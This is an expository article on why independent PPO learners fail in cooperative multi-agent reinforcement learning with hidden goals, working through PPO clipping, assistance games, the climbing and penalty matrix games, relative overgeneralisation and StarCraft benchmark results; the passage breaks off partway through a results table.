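# Why independent PPO learners fail in cooperative tasks with hidden goals, and what makes failure more or less likely

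## Independent PPO and cooperative tasks with a hidden goal

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in a shared environment. Independent PPO (IPPO) is among the simplest ways to do this. Each agent runs proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard single-agent algorithm, and treats the other agents as part of its environment.

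Independent PPO works well on some cooperative benchmarks, despite being a crude method. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that it matched or beat more elaborate methods in several hard battles from the video game StarCraft II. It does much worse when one agent has to help another whose goal it cannot see, like a kitchen helper who must start passing ingredients before anyone has named the dish.

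### One PPO update, with numbers

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that maps an observation $s$ to a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action $a$. The return is the total reward from some moment to the end of the episode, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$ (with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one). A second network, the critic, predicts the return from $s$ under the current policy, and this prediction is called the value estimate $V(s)$.

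The advantage of an action is how much better things went than the critic predicted. Over a single step the prediction error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. PPO normally adds up the errors of the following steps too, $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, and the setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, decides how fast the later ones fade. A low $\lambda$ leans on the critic. A high one leans on the rewards that actually arrived, which are honest but noisy.

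The obvious way to learn is to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. The trouble is step size, because a network that trains repeatedly on the same small batch of experience can lurch a long way on the strength of a few lucky episodes. PPO's remedy, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, starts from the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new policy's probability of the action taken and the old policy's probability of it. The algorithm then maximises the average over the batch of

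$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big).$$

Clipping replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value Schulman and colleagues suggest, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

A toy case with a hidden goal shows what this does. In each one-step episode, the learner sees a block that is the right colour a quarter of the time, but only its partner can tell whether it is. The reward is 1 for taking the right block, $-1$ for taking a wrong one and 0 for leaving it alone. Suppose the learner takes the block with probability 0.4 and does not yet use its partner's behaviour. In ten typical episodes, it takes one right block and three wrong ones, and leaves six. The average return is $-0.2$. If the critic has learned to predict exactly that, the advantages are $1 + 0.2 = 1.2$ for the right block, $-0.8$ for each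 wrong one and $0.2$ for each block left alone.

All ten episodes look the same to the learner, so it cannot raise the probability of the one good grab without also raising that of the three bad ones. The only thing the update can change is a single number, the probability of taking a block:

| New probability of taking the block | Objective without clipping | Objective with clipping ($\epsilon = 0.2$) |
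|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.28 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 0.200 | −0.048 |

Without clipping, the best update on this evidence is to stop taking blocks altogether, after only ten episodes. With clipping, the best update lowers the probability of grabbing from 0.40 to 0.32, where the ratio for grabbing is exactly 0.8. Below 0.32, the clip makes the terms for the three failures constant, so they no longer push the probability down, while the one success still counts in full and pushes it back up. The formula is designed to ignore a change in the ratio when it would improve the objective and keep it when it would make the objective worse.

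Clipping slows this decline but doesn't reverse it. If later batches have the same proportions, ten such updates reduce the probability from 40% to about 4%, and a learner that takes one block in twenty-five has very little experience from which to discover that its partner's movements reveal the colour. PPO implementations often add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random, which partly counteracts the decline. The clip is also not a hard limit, because it only removes the incentive to move the probability further, and what the network learns from other observations can still push the probability past it.

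The evidence for clipping is good in the setting Schulman and colleagues had in mind, one agent in a stable environment. They ran each variant on seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds per task (a seed is one training run with its own random starting point) and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. With neither clipping nor any other restraint, the average was $-0.39$, largely because of a very low score on one task.

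### Several learners at once

In independent PPO, every agent follows this same procedure, and its policy and critic both take only its own observations as input. The algorithm treats the agent's partners as part of the environment.

One difficulty is non-stationarity, which means that the environment an agent faces keeps changing, because the other agents in it are learning too or because the goal itself changes. An action that earned a high reward earlier may earn a low one now. The usual guarantees that learning will converge assume a stationary environment, so independent learners lose them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that such a learner cannot always distinguish randomness in the environment from a partner's exploration. They suspect that PPO's clipping reduces the problem, since it limits how fast each agent's policy changes.

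Credit assignment means working out which agent's action caused a reward. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compute every agent's advantage from the team's reward, in place of individual rewards that the game does not provide. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.5, the learner stands still, and its partner then scores a point. Standing still gets an advantage of $+0.5$. Such errors average out only over many episodes, and the noise is worst early in training, when the learner's own contribution is smallest.

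The usual alternative to a purely local critic is MAPPO (multi-agent PPO). *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from IPPO by its critic, which also receives information that the individual agents lack. This is possible because the critic is used only during training, to compute advantages. Afterwards the agents act from their policies alone, which receive the same local observations under either method. Yu and colleagues could draw no distinction between the two methods in a set of football scenarios where each player's observation already describes the whole pitch.

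The distinction does matter for a hidden goal, but its effect is limited. A critic that sees the goal can allow for some goals being harder than others, which removes some noise from the advantages, but it does not pass the goal on to the policy. In the toy case above, the advantage of taking blocks blindly would be the same on average even if the critic knew the right colour. Yu and colleagues tested two small navigation tasks in which only an agent's partner knows the agent's target landmark and can send it messages. IPPO solved both and finished only slightly below MAPPO. Hidden information alone therefore does not make independent PPO fail, at least when the agent that has the information can send it through a dedicated channel and wrong guesses carry no special penalty.

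Independent PPO agents can share networks or have separate ones. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use one set of policy weights and one set of critic weights for all agents, which pools their experience. Yu and colleagues do the same where the agents have the same observation and action spaces, and train separate networks in the one task where they don't. Agents with and without access to the goal differ in this way, so whether to share weights between them is a design decision. A shared network has to infer from its input which role the agent has.

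### Where the hidden goal enters

The standard formal model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It consists of a set of agents, a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each agent, a rule $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{u})$ giving the probability of the next state after the joint action $\mathbf{u}$, a single team reward $r(s, \mathbf{u})$, an observation rule that determines what each agent sees of the state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its actions using only its own history of observations and actions. The team aims to find the joint policy with the highest expected return.

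This definition doesn't include a goal, but one can be added. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) does this for two players, an informed partner (called the human) and a learner (called the assistant). The goal is a parameter $\theta$ that is drawn at the start together with the first state and stays fixed for the episode. Only the informed partner observes $\theta$. The reward becomes $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ is the informed partner's action and $a^R$ is the learner's. A hidden goal is therefore a part of the state that determines which actions are rewarded and that one agent doesn't observe.

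Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, had studied a narrower version called the hidden-goal Markov decision process. The assistant sees the world's state and the other agent's actions, and only the goal is hidden. The other agent follows some policy, not necessarily a good one, which is treated as part of the environment. Each possible goal defines an ordinary Markov decision process over the same states, and in each episode the assistant faces one of these without knowing which. If it knew the goal, it could act on the current state alone. Since it doesn't, its policy has to depend on history, because any earlier move by the other agent may be evidence about the goal.

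Helping an agent whose goal is hidden is, in the worst case, as hard as planning under partial observability in general, even if the world itself contains no randomness. But the proof relies on an agent whose actions reveal practically nothing about its goal until the episode is over, and Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological. They also study a much easier variant, in which the other agent acts competently, accepts help when it is useful, and loses nothing when it isn't. An assistant that knows the agent's policy can then offer whatever help looks best at each step, without planning ahead. Compared with an assistant that knows the goal, it loses on average no more than the entropy of the goal distribution, a measure of how uncertain the goal is at the outset. With eight equally likely goals, that is an average of at most three missed bonuses, however long the episode. So a hidden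 goal can be a mild handicap when wrong guesses carry no penalty and the partner's actions are informative. Many of the environments where independent PPO fails lack one or both of these properties.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the informed agent a player who also chooses a policy. In this game, now usually called an assistance game, two players have the same reward but only one knows the parameter $\theta$, which gives the informed player a reason to teach the other.

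In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and only the person knows it. The person first makes two items. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Let $\theta$ be 0.52. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, since one of each is worth only 1. If the robot assumes the person chose this way and initially considers every $\theta$ equally likely, it concludes that $\theta$ is above one half, 0.75 on average. It then makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 at the true $\theta$. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that the two kinds were about equally valuable and made 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.04, the person gains 3.2 from the robot.

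### Freezing the partner

Many experiments avoid having two agents learn at once by fixing the informed partner's policy in advance and training only the other agent. Finding the best response to a fixed partner is the same as solving a single-agent problem under partial observability (a POMDP), a result from Shah and colleagues (2020) that *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) builds on.

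To see why, take the learner's point of view. The true state is the pair $(s, \theta)$. The learner picks an action $a^R$. The partner's action $a^H$ comes from its frozen policy $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, and the world then moves to a new state. For the learner, the chance of landing in $s'$ is

$$\sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; P(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R).$$

If $\pi^H$ stays fixed, so does this sum, and the partner is just another source of randomness. While the partner is still learning, the sum changes after every update, which makes the learning problem non-stationary.

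What remains is the hidden goal. An ideal learner would keep a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each possible goal, and after each action of the partner multiply it by how likely that action was under each goal:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

Suppose the goal is a red or a blue object, equally likely at first, and the partner steps towards its goal 80% of the time and towards the other object 20% of the time. After one step towards red, the belief in red is 0.8, and after a second it is about 0.94. If the two objects lie in the same direction, the partner's steps don't distinguish between them and the belief stays at one half. PPO doesn't carry out this calculation. A network with memory can learn to approximate it, but only to the extent that doing so raises its reward.

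Freezing the partner removes non-stationarity, so if PPO still fails, something else must be the cause. Laidlaw and colleagues found such a failure in a Minecraft building game, where their PPO assistant gave a frozen partner no measurable help. But a frozen partner can't learn to teach, so the learner has to interpret whatever policy the partner started with, even if that is the solo behaviour that misleads the robot in the paperclip example.

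Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a different reduction to a single-agent problem, which is easily confused with this one. They imagine a coordinator that chooses both players' policies in advance, knowing all the information the players share. The resulting problem has only $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a possible goal, which makes it far easier than a general Dec-POMDP. Two independent PPO learners training simultaneously have no coordinator and no frozen partner, so neither reduction applies.

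Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study this remaining case, with both agents learning separately. In each round of their game, the informed agent sees the current goal and acts, the uninformed one sees that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Even with only ten goals and ten actions for each agent, there are $10^{20}$ possible policy pairs. They give efficient algorithms whose average reward over many rounds approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false.

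Their method bears directly on non-stationarity. The informed agent plans for both agents and rarely changes its plan, while the uninformed agent uses a method suited to following a target that moves occasionally. The pair's loss from poor coordination depends on how often the informed agent switches plans. Independent PPO, as people usually run it, has no such arrangement. Both agents update after every batch, so each is a moving target for the other. The 63% ceiling is a worst-case result, so it doesn't explain why a particular PPO run fails on a particular small grid, but it does mean that we shouldn't expect a general efficient method to find the best joint behaviour every time.

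### What the uninformed learner has to do all at once

The uninformed learner has to try actions to find out which ones lead to reward. It has to infer the goal from its partner's actions and remember that evidence, since the revealing action may have come thirty steps earlier. It also has to work out whether each reward came from its own action, its partner's, or a lucky guess about the goal.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point to an asymmetry that makes the last of these worse. After each round, the informed agent, which knows the goal, can work out what every other action would have earned, while the uninformed agent learns only what its own action earned. For example, if the uninformed agent takes the red block and loses a point, it does not find out that blue was right.

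These jobs also depend on each other. Remembering the partner's moves helps only if the learner acts on what it infers from them, acting on the inference helps only once it is fairly accurate, and the inference improves only if the learner has learned from the rewards for acting which clues matter. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute PPO's trouble in Minecraft to having to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time, from one very noisy signal.

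Failed training in these tasks tends to settle into one of a few patterns. In a collapse to inaction, the learner avoids all rewarded objects because most of its early attempts lost points. In indiscriminate action, it takes everything within reach because the penalty for mistakes is too small for the goal to matter much. Sometimes one agent does all the work, and the other never learns to contribute because it receives the same team reward either way. In relative overgeneralisation, both agents act but keep to a safe, inferior combination of actions because the best combination brings a penalty whenever only one of them attempts it.

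## Matrix games that punish uncoordinated actions

Independent learners can settle on an inferior joint action even when nothing is hidden from them. The simplest example is a matrix game, in which two agents act simultaneously and a table gives their shared reward for each pair of actions. The game has no state, so the agents have nothing to infer or remember, and the shared reward rules out any conflict of interest.

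### The climbing game, step by step

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) proposed the climbing game in a study of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and gradually comes to choose the action with the highest estimate. The rewards below follow the layout in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022). The margins give each action's average reward against a partner that acts at random.

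| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C | Agent 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Agent 2's average | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The best outcome is 11, when both agents play A. But training starts with policies close to uniform, so each action's average reward is at first close to its average in the margins, and C's is much the highest for both agents. Independent PPO's advantages favor C for the same reason. The average over all nine cells is −3.4, so C has an average advantage of +7.1 for agent 1 and +5.1 for agent 2, while A and B have negative advantages for both.

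So both agents drift towards C, where the reward is 5. Once agent 1 plays C more than about 92% of the time (and splits the rest evenly), B gives agent 2 a higher expected reward than C, so agent 2 switches to B for a reward of 6. With agent 2 nearly always playing B, agent 1 switches to B as well, because the reward is then 7 instead of 6. The learners in Claus and Boutilier's experiment moved from (C, C) to (C, B) to (B, B) in this way and stayed there.

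(B, B) is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that either agent would lower the reward by changing its action alone. Agent 1 would get −30 by switching to A and 6 by switching to C, and agent 2 would get −30 from A and 0 from C. (A, A) is also a strict Nash equilibrium, and its reward is 4 higher.

This is relative overgeneralisation. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, trace it to each agent learning from data that depends on its partner's unfinished policy, so a good action can earn a low reward because of what the partner did. In the climbing game, if agent 2 splits its remaining plays evenly between the other two actions, A becomes agent 1's best choice only once agent 2 plays A about 65% of the time. Agent 2 starts by playing A a third of the time, then plays it less and less because its own early results with A are just as bad.

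### Larger penalties

Claus and Boutilier's penalty game has an adjustable penalty $k \le 0$. The pair earns 10 if one agent plays A and the other C, 2 if both play B, $k$ if both play A or both play C, and 0 otherwise. Against a random partner, A and C each average $(10 + k)/3$ and B averages 2/3, so B is the better first choice once $k$ falls below −8. Over 100 trials, Claus and Boutilier found that learners reached a reward of 10 less often as the penalty grew. A pair that earns 10 early on by chance may still rate A and C highly.

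In 2021, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, ran both games with neural networks. Each episode repeated the game 25 times, both agents shared one network, and the PPO methods trained for 2.5 million steps with five seeds. These are average returns per episode at the best evaluation point in training:

| Game | Best possible | IPPO | MAPPO |
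|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 275 | 175 | 175 |
| Penalty, $k = 0$ | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Penalty, $k = -25, -50, -75$ or $-100$ | 250 | 50 | 50 |

A return of 175 is exactly 7 per round, and a return of 50 is 2 per round. Every seed gave the same result. All four penalties are far below −8, which explains why raising the penalty from 25 to 100 made no further difference.

MAPPO's critic did not help because it predicts the return from the state. These games have no state, so the critic learns a single number. Only a critic that also took the partner's action as input could distinguish action A being bad in general from A being bad when the partner plays B.

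Christianos and colleagues got a different result in the penalty game with $k = -100$, where their MAPPO agents reached 10, although the agents still missed the best outcome in the climbing game. Their agents had separate networks, which may explain some of the difference. A shared network probably starts with nearly the same policy for both agents, which is a handicap when they have to choose different actions. But given the averages above, success with separate networks is still unexpected.

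### Is the learning partner to blame?

When agents share a reward and use exact gradients, independent learning is the same as gradient ascent on the team's return. Non-stationarity, which arises because each agent is adapting to a partner that is also changing, therefore does not by itself explain failure in this setting. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) proved this equivalence for agents that each see only their own observations and have limited memory, so it also covers shared-reward tasks with a hidden goal.

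The proof is short. Agent 1 has parameters $\theta_1$ and history $h^1$, and agent 2 has $\theta_2$ and $h^2$. Each picks its action without seeing the other's choice, so the probability of a joint action is a product and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(a^1, a^2 \mid h^1, h^2) = \log \pi_1(a^1 \mid h^1; \theta_1) + \log \pi_2(a^2 \mid h^2; \theta_2).$$

A policy gradient multiplies the return by the gradient of this logarithm. Differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$ makes the second term vanish, which leaves

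$$\nabla_{\theta_1} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_1(a^1_t \mid h^1_t; \theta_1)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the team's expected return and $R$ is the return of one episode. Agent 1 can estimate this from its own actions and the shared reward, without knowing what agent 2 did. The same holds for agent 2. If both update at once with the same step size, the pair has taken one step of gradient ascent on $J$.

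A partner's learning does not by itself explain failure, because the team's return goes up when the agents use exact gradients and small enough steps. Large steps can fail because each agent's gradient is correct only for the partner's old policy, so two large updates can cancel each other. PPO also departs from the theorem's assumptions by clipping, reusing each batch several times and relying on learned critics.

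What remains even with perfect gradients is the shape of $J$. Peshkin and colleagues also show that every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum for gradient ascent over separate policies, and (B, B) is one. Suppose both agents move from B to A together, each playing A with probability $q$ and B otherwise. Their average reward is

$$11q^2 - 60q(1-q) + 7(1-q)^2 = 78q^2 - 74q + 7.$$

The average payoff falls from 7 to about −10.6 when $q$, each agent's probability of playing A, is near one half, and it returns to 7 only when $q$ is about 0.95. This happens because separate policies cannot randomize between (A, A) and (B, B) without sometimes choosing mismatched actions. A single controller that picked both actions together could move probability directly from (B, B) to (A, A), raising the average with every shift.

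A learner can also get stuck where its gradient is zero. In another game that Peshkin and colleagues discuss, agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, where the pair earns 5, and a risky branch, where the pair earns 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. As long as agent 2 plays each of its two actions between 25% and 75% of the time, the risky branch earns at most 5 on average, so agent 1 has no reason to leave the safe one. But if agent 1 always chooses the safe branch, agent 2's choices in the risky branch don't affect the reward, so its gradient is zero and it never learns to commit to an action. Something similar can happen with a hidden goal, when one agent stops attempting the risky part of a task before the other has learned to make it safe.

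### Misleading samples

Learners estimate gradients from a limited batch of experience. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) shows that this can move independent learners towards a worse outcome even when the exact gradient points to the best one. For example, suppose two agents each choose A or B. If both play A, each gets 12. If both play B, each gets 2. If they differ, the one that played A gets 0 and the other gets 6. The agents don't share rewards, but both do best when both play A. Against a partner that chooses A or B with equal probability, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so the exact gradient moves both agents towards A.

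Suppose they play four rounds, in which agent 1 chooses A, B, A, B and agent 2 chooses B, A, B, A. Both get 0 every time they choose A and 6 every time they choose B, so both move towards B. Each agent has tried each action exactly twice, as its policy implies, and only the pairing was unlucky. Nearly a third of all four-round batches contain no (A, A) round. Real batches are much larger, but in a long task any particular situation may come up only a few times per batch.

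Corrado and Hanna's remedy, CoSER, collects training data with a central policy that raises the probability of undersampled joint actions. In tests with MAPPO and 100 seeds per task, it raised the success rate by 15 percentage points in a small grid world, 19 in a task where two agents push a boulder, and 10 in a foraging task. They had first rescaled the rewards in some games so that the gradient pointed towards cooperation at the start of training. Without rescaling, it did not do so in most of these games. CoSER therefore reduces noise but can't fix the failure in the original climbing game. It also needs central control of every agent's actions during training, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

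### What the convergence proofs cover

Claus and Boutilier argued that independent Q-learners in repeated shared-reward games almost surely end up at an equilibrium if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, each agent keeps trying every action, and exploration fades out over time. They doubted that this guarantee would help much in complicated games, because fading exploration makes each move towards a better outcome slower than the last. The guarantee also doesn't specify which equilibrium the agents reach, so they could end up at (B, B).

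Later theory extends such results to potential games. In these games, when one agent alone changes what it does, its reward changes by the same amount as a function shared by all agents, called the potential. Any shared-reward game is a potential game, with the reward as the potential. When all agents see the full state, several independent methods provably converge to Nash equilibria.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, give what they believe is the first such proof for agents that do not see the full state. Each agent keeps a window of its own recent observations and actions, estimates which windows follow which and what they pay, and moves its policy part of the way towards the best action for each window. With high probability, at least one of the joint policies that this process goes through is close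 to a Nash equilibrium. The data it needs grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential, and not exponentially in the number of agents. The assumptions are:

- Each agent has its own state, which only its own actions affect and only it observes. The agents influence each other through rewards alone.
- The rewards have a potential at every step.
- Old evidence fades. If two histories lead to different beliefs about the state, the same new action and observation must bring those beliefs closer together by at least a fixed proportion.
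- Every observation has at least some minimum probability in every state.
- The policies that arise during learning visit, often enough, the windows that a best response would visit.

Together, these conditions exclude tasks in which a learner infers a goal by watching its partner. If the goal is part of the partner's state, the learner never observes anything that depends on it. If the goal is a fixed, unseen part of the learner's own state, old evidence does not fade, because an uninformative observation leaves two different beliefs about the goal as far apart as before. The algorithm is also not PPO, and the proof guarantees an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. The climbing game, which has only one state, meets these conditions, and the equilibrium with a payoff of 7 satisfies the guarantee.

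### Full and partial observability

Agents in the climbing game fail even though nothing is hidden from them, so full observability does not prevent failure when mistakes are heavily penalized. Observability matters more without such penalties. Lee, Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, compared independent learners with multi-agent methods using five seeds and default settings. In a fully observable two-player version of Space Invaders, independent deep Q-learning did well, though MAPPO did better. Rewarding both players with the team's total score instead of their individual scores did not hurt independent deep Q-learning, so credit assignment was not a serious obstacle there. The game demands little coordination, since the players can move past each other and each can shoot as many aliens as possible.

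Lee and colleagues also used a navigation task in which only an agent's partner knows that agent's target. The independent methods, including PPO, ended below the multi-agent ones, except for deep Q-learning with a recurrent network, whose memory brought it level with them. Yu and colleagues had found IPPO only slightly behind MAPPO on the same kind of task, and the lack of tuning in Lee and colleagues' experiment may explain the gap.

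Papoudakis and colleagues saw a related pattern in a simulated warehouse where each robot sees only its immediate surroundings. With two robots, IPPO scored 20.2 and MAPPO 21.2. With four robots in the same small warehouse, IPPO scored 31.8 and MAPPO 49.4. They attribute this gap to the need to keep robots from blocking each other in narrow passages.

### Remedies and what they cost

Christianos and colleagues' algorithm, Pareto Actor-Critic, rates each action assuming the partner will respond in the best possible way. In the climbing game this gives A, B and C ratings of 11, 7 and 6 for agent 1, and 11, 7 and 5 for agent 2, so both learn to choose A. It was the only method they tested that found the best outcome in the penalty game and both the two-agent and three-agent climbing games. In a two-agent foraging task where a failed attempt carries a penalty of 0.6, its return was close to the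 maximum of 1, while MAPPO's stayed near or below zero.

The method needs a critic that evaluates every combination of the partners' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. An approximation that considers agents in pairs takes less computation, but it failed in the three-agent climbing game. The method also tends to overestimate returns unless it trains the critic on rewards from several consecutive steps. Its central assumption, that partners choose the best response, is also doubtful when the goal is hidden, because a partner can't choose the best response to a goal it doesn't know.

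Other remedies weaken the effect of bad results. Early versions of Q-learning did this by raising an action's estimate after good outcomes and lowering it little or not at all after bad ones. That works in small games with deterministic rewards, but it worsens neural networks' tendency to overestimate values. Zhao and colleagues apply the idea to MAPPO by setting every negative advantage to zero, so the update never directly lowers an action's probability. Their version found the best outcomes in the matrix games, beat strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. The tests included simulated robots and the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Zhao and colleagues prove that the altered update leaves an optimal policy unchanged, but not that training will reach one, and they leave random rewards for future work.

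Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put this optimism on a more formal footing. They replace the average of an action's possible values $Q$ with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Q}\big],$$

which approaches the ordinary average as $\beta$ shrinks to zero and the best possible case as $\beta$ grows. Against a random partner in the climbing game, $\beta = 0.2$ gives agent 1's action A a value of 6.0 and C a value of 4.3, where the plain averages were −6.3 and 3.7. The version that agents can run separately assumes that the environment's transitions are deterministic, and it uses an approximation to the exact gradient.

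Optimism makes sense when an action fails because the partner has not caught up yet. With a hidden goal, an action may fail because the learner guessed wrong, and waiting for the partner to improve won't fix that. In the earlier toy case of coloured blocks, a block is right a quarter of the time, and the reward is 1 for taking a right block and −1 for taking a wrong one. Consider a learner that ignores its partner, has an accurate critic and sets negative advantages to zero. When it takes 40% of blocks, the average advantage after zeroing is 0.3 for taking and 0.2 for leaving, so it learns to take more. The two averages are equal when it takes two blocks in three, which gives an average reward of −0.33 per episode, compared with 0 for never taking a block. However, the optimistic learner keeps gathering experience from which it could discover that its partner's movements reveal the colour.

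## StarCraft battles, where independent PPO does well

Independent learners fail in the climbing game because an action that the partner does not match brings a heavy penalty. StarCraft II battles seem to contain few such traps, and independent PPO (IPPO) does well in them. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of small battles in which each agent controls one unit, sees only what is within its range and cannot send messages. Teams of 2 to 27 units share one reward and fight the game's built-in AI. Although each agent's view is limited, all agents have the same fixed goal of destroying the enemy.

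### The 2020 experiment

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran IPPO on 16 SMAC maps, with the built-in AI at its hardest level. The agents' networks had no recurrent memory. On most maps, each agent received its last four observations at once, so it could detect recent movement but not remember how the battle began.

The paper compared IPPO's median win rates after 10 million training steps with published figures for MAPPO, whose critic also sees the full state. On the corridor map, where six units hold a narrow passage against 24, IPPO won 80% of its test battles and MAPPO won none. On 6h_vs_8z, which has six friendly units and eight enemies, IPPO won 60% and MAPPO won 8.95%. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the enemy has one more unit, IPPO won 90% and MAPPO won 80%. On all three maps, IPPO also beat QMIX, a leading method at the time that combines the agents' individual value estimates into one estimate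 for the team.

The MAPPO figures came from an anonymous preprint of September 2020, so the two methods differed in code and tuning as well as in their critics. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they replaced the local critic in their own program with one that received the full state. The full-state version did substantially worse on a selection of hard maps. They suggest that the full state can make learning harder because it is larger and contains irrelevant information.

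IPPO performed poorly on all six maps tested when neither the policy nor the critic was clipped. Clipping the policy was essential to IPPO's strong results, while clipping the critic's updates helped only on some maps, including corridor.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested whether clipping helps only by making learning slower and therefore steadier. They lowered the learning rate of the unclipped version, but it still performed worse than IPPO. This makes sense because a lower learning rate shrinks useful and harmful changes alike, while clipping acts only on actions whose probabilities have already moved a long way. The result fits their suspicion that clipping reduces non-stationarity. But clipping also helps a single agent in a stable environment, as Schulman and colleagues' robot tasks showed, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit has to do with partners. Clipping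 is not always an advantage, since plain policy gradient beat PPO in a task where agents share a key and cannot see each other's help.

### A theory of clipping in teams

Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, tried to explain the benefit mathematically. The theory behind PPO promises an improvement if the new policy stays close to the old one, but only in a stationary environment, which independent learners lack. Sun and colleagues therefore limit the changes of all the agents together. For agent $k$ in a team of $N$, they prove that

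$$J(\tilde\pi_k) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_j - \frac{2N\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The left side is the change in the agent's expected return. $U_j$ is the estimated gain from agent $j$'s new policy, based on data from the old policies, $\xi$ is the largest possible size of an advantage, and $\alpha$ measures the total change in all the agents' policies. The deduction grows with the number of agents, so larger teams should use a tighter clipping range. In the paper's SMAC experiments, the best clipping range depended strongly on team size, and IPPO and MAPPO performed about equally well.

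The bound is too loose to guarantee an improvement at ordinary settings. The apparent gains can add up to at most $2\xi\alpha$, but with two agents and $\gamma = 0.99$, the deduction is $396\xi\alpha$. Both shrink in proportion as the update gets smaller, so the formula cannot guarantee an improvement however small the update is. The case for clipping in teams therefore rests on the experiments.

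Even a guarantee that return never falls would not help a team leave a poor equilibrium. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed this limit with a stag hunt, in which agents must attack the prey together and a lone attempt is penalised by 2 points. IPPO failed because of relative overgeneralisation, as it does in the climbing game. They suspect that the problem doesn't arise in SMAC because a battle unfolds over time, which turns one difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones. A unit that opens fire alone still does damage, and its teammates can join in a moment later.

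### What careful tuning changed

When Yu and colleagues tuned both methods and trained them on 23 SMAC maps, with six seeds per map, MAPPO's apparent weakness disappeared. The table gives median win rates in percent for five hard maps and one easy one, 2s3z. The last column is for MAPPO with separate networks for each agent.

| Map | IPPO | MAPPO | MAPPO, separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 98.4 | 100 | 82.2 |
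| 6h_vs_8z | 84.4 | 88.3 | 11.4 |
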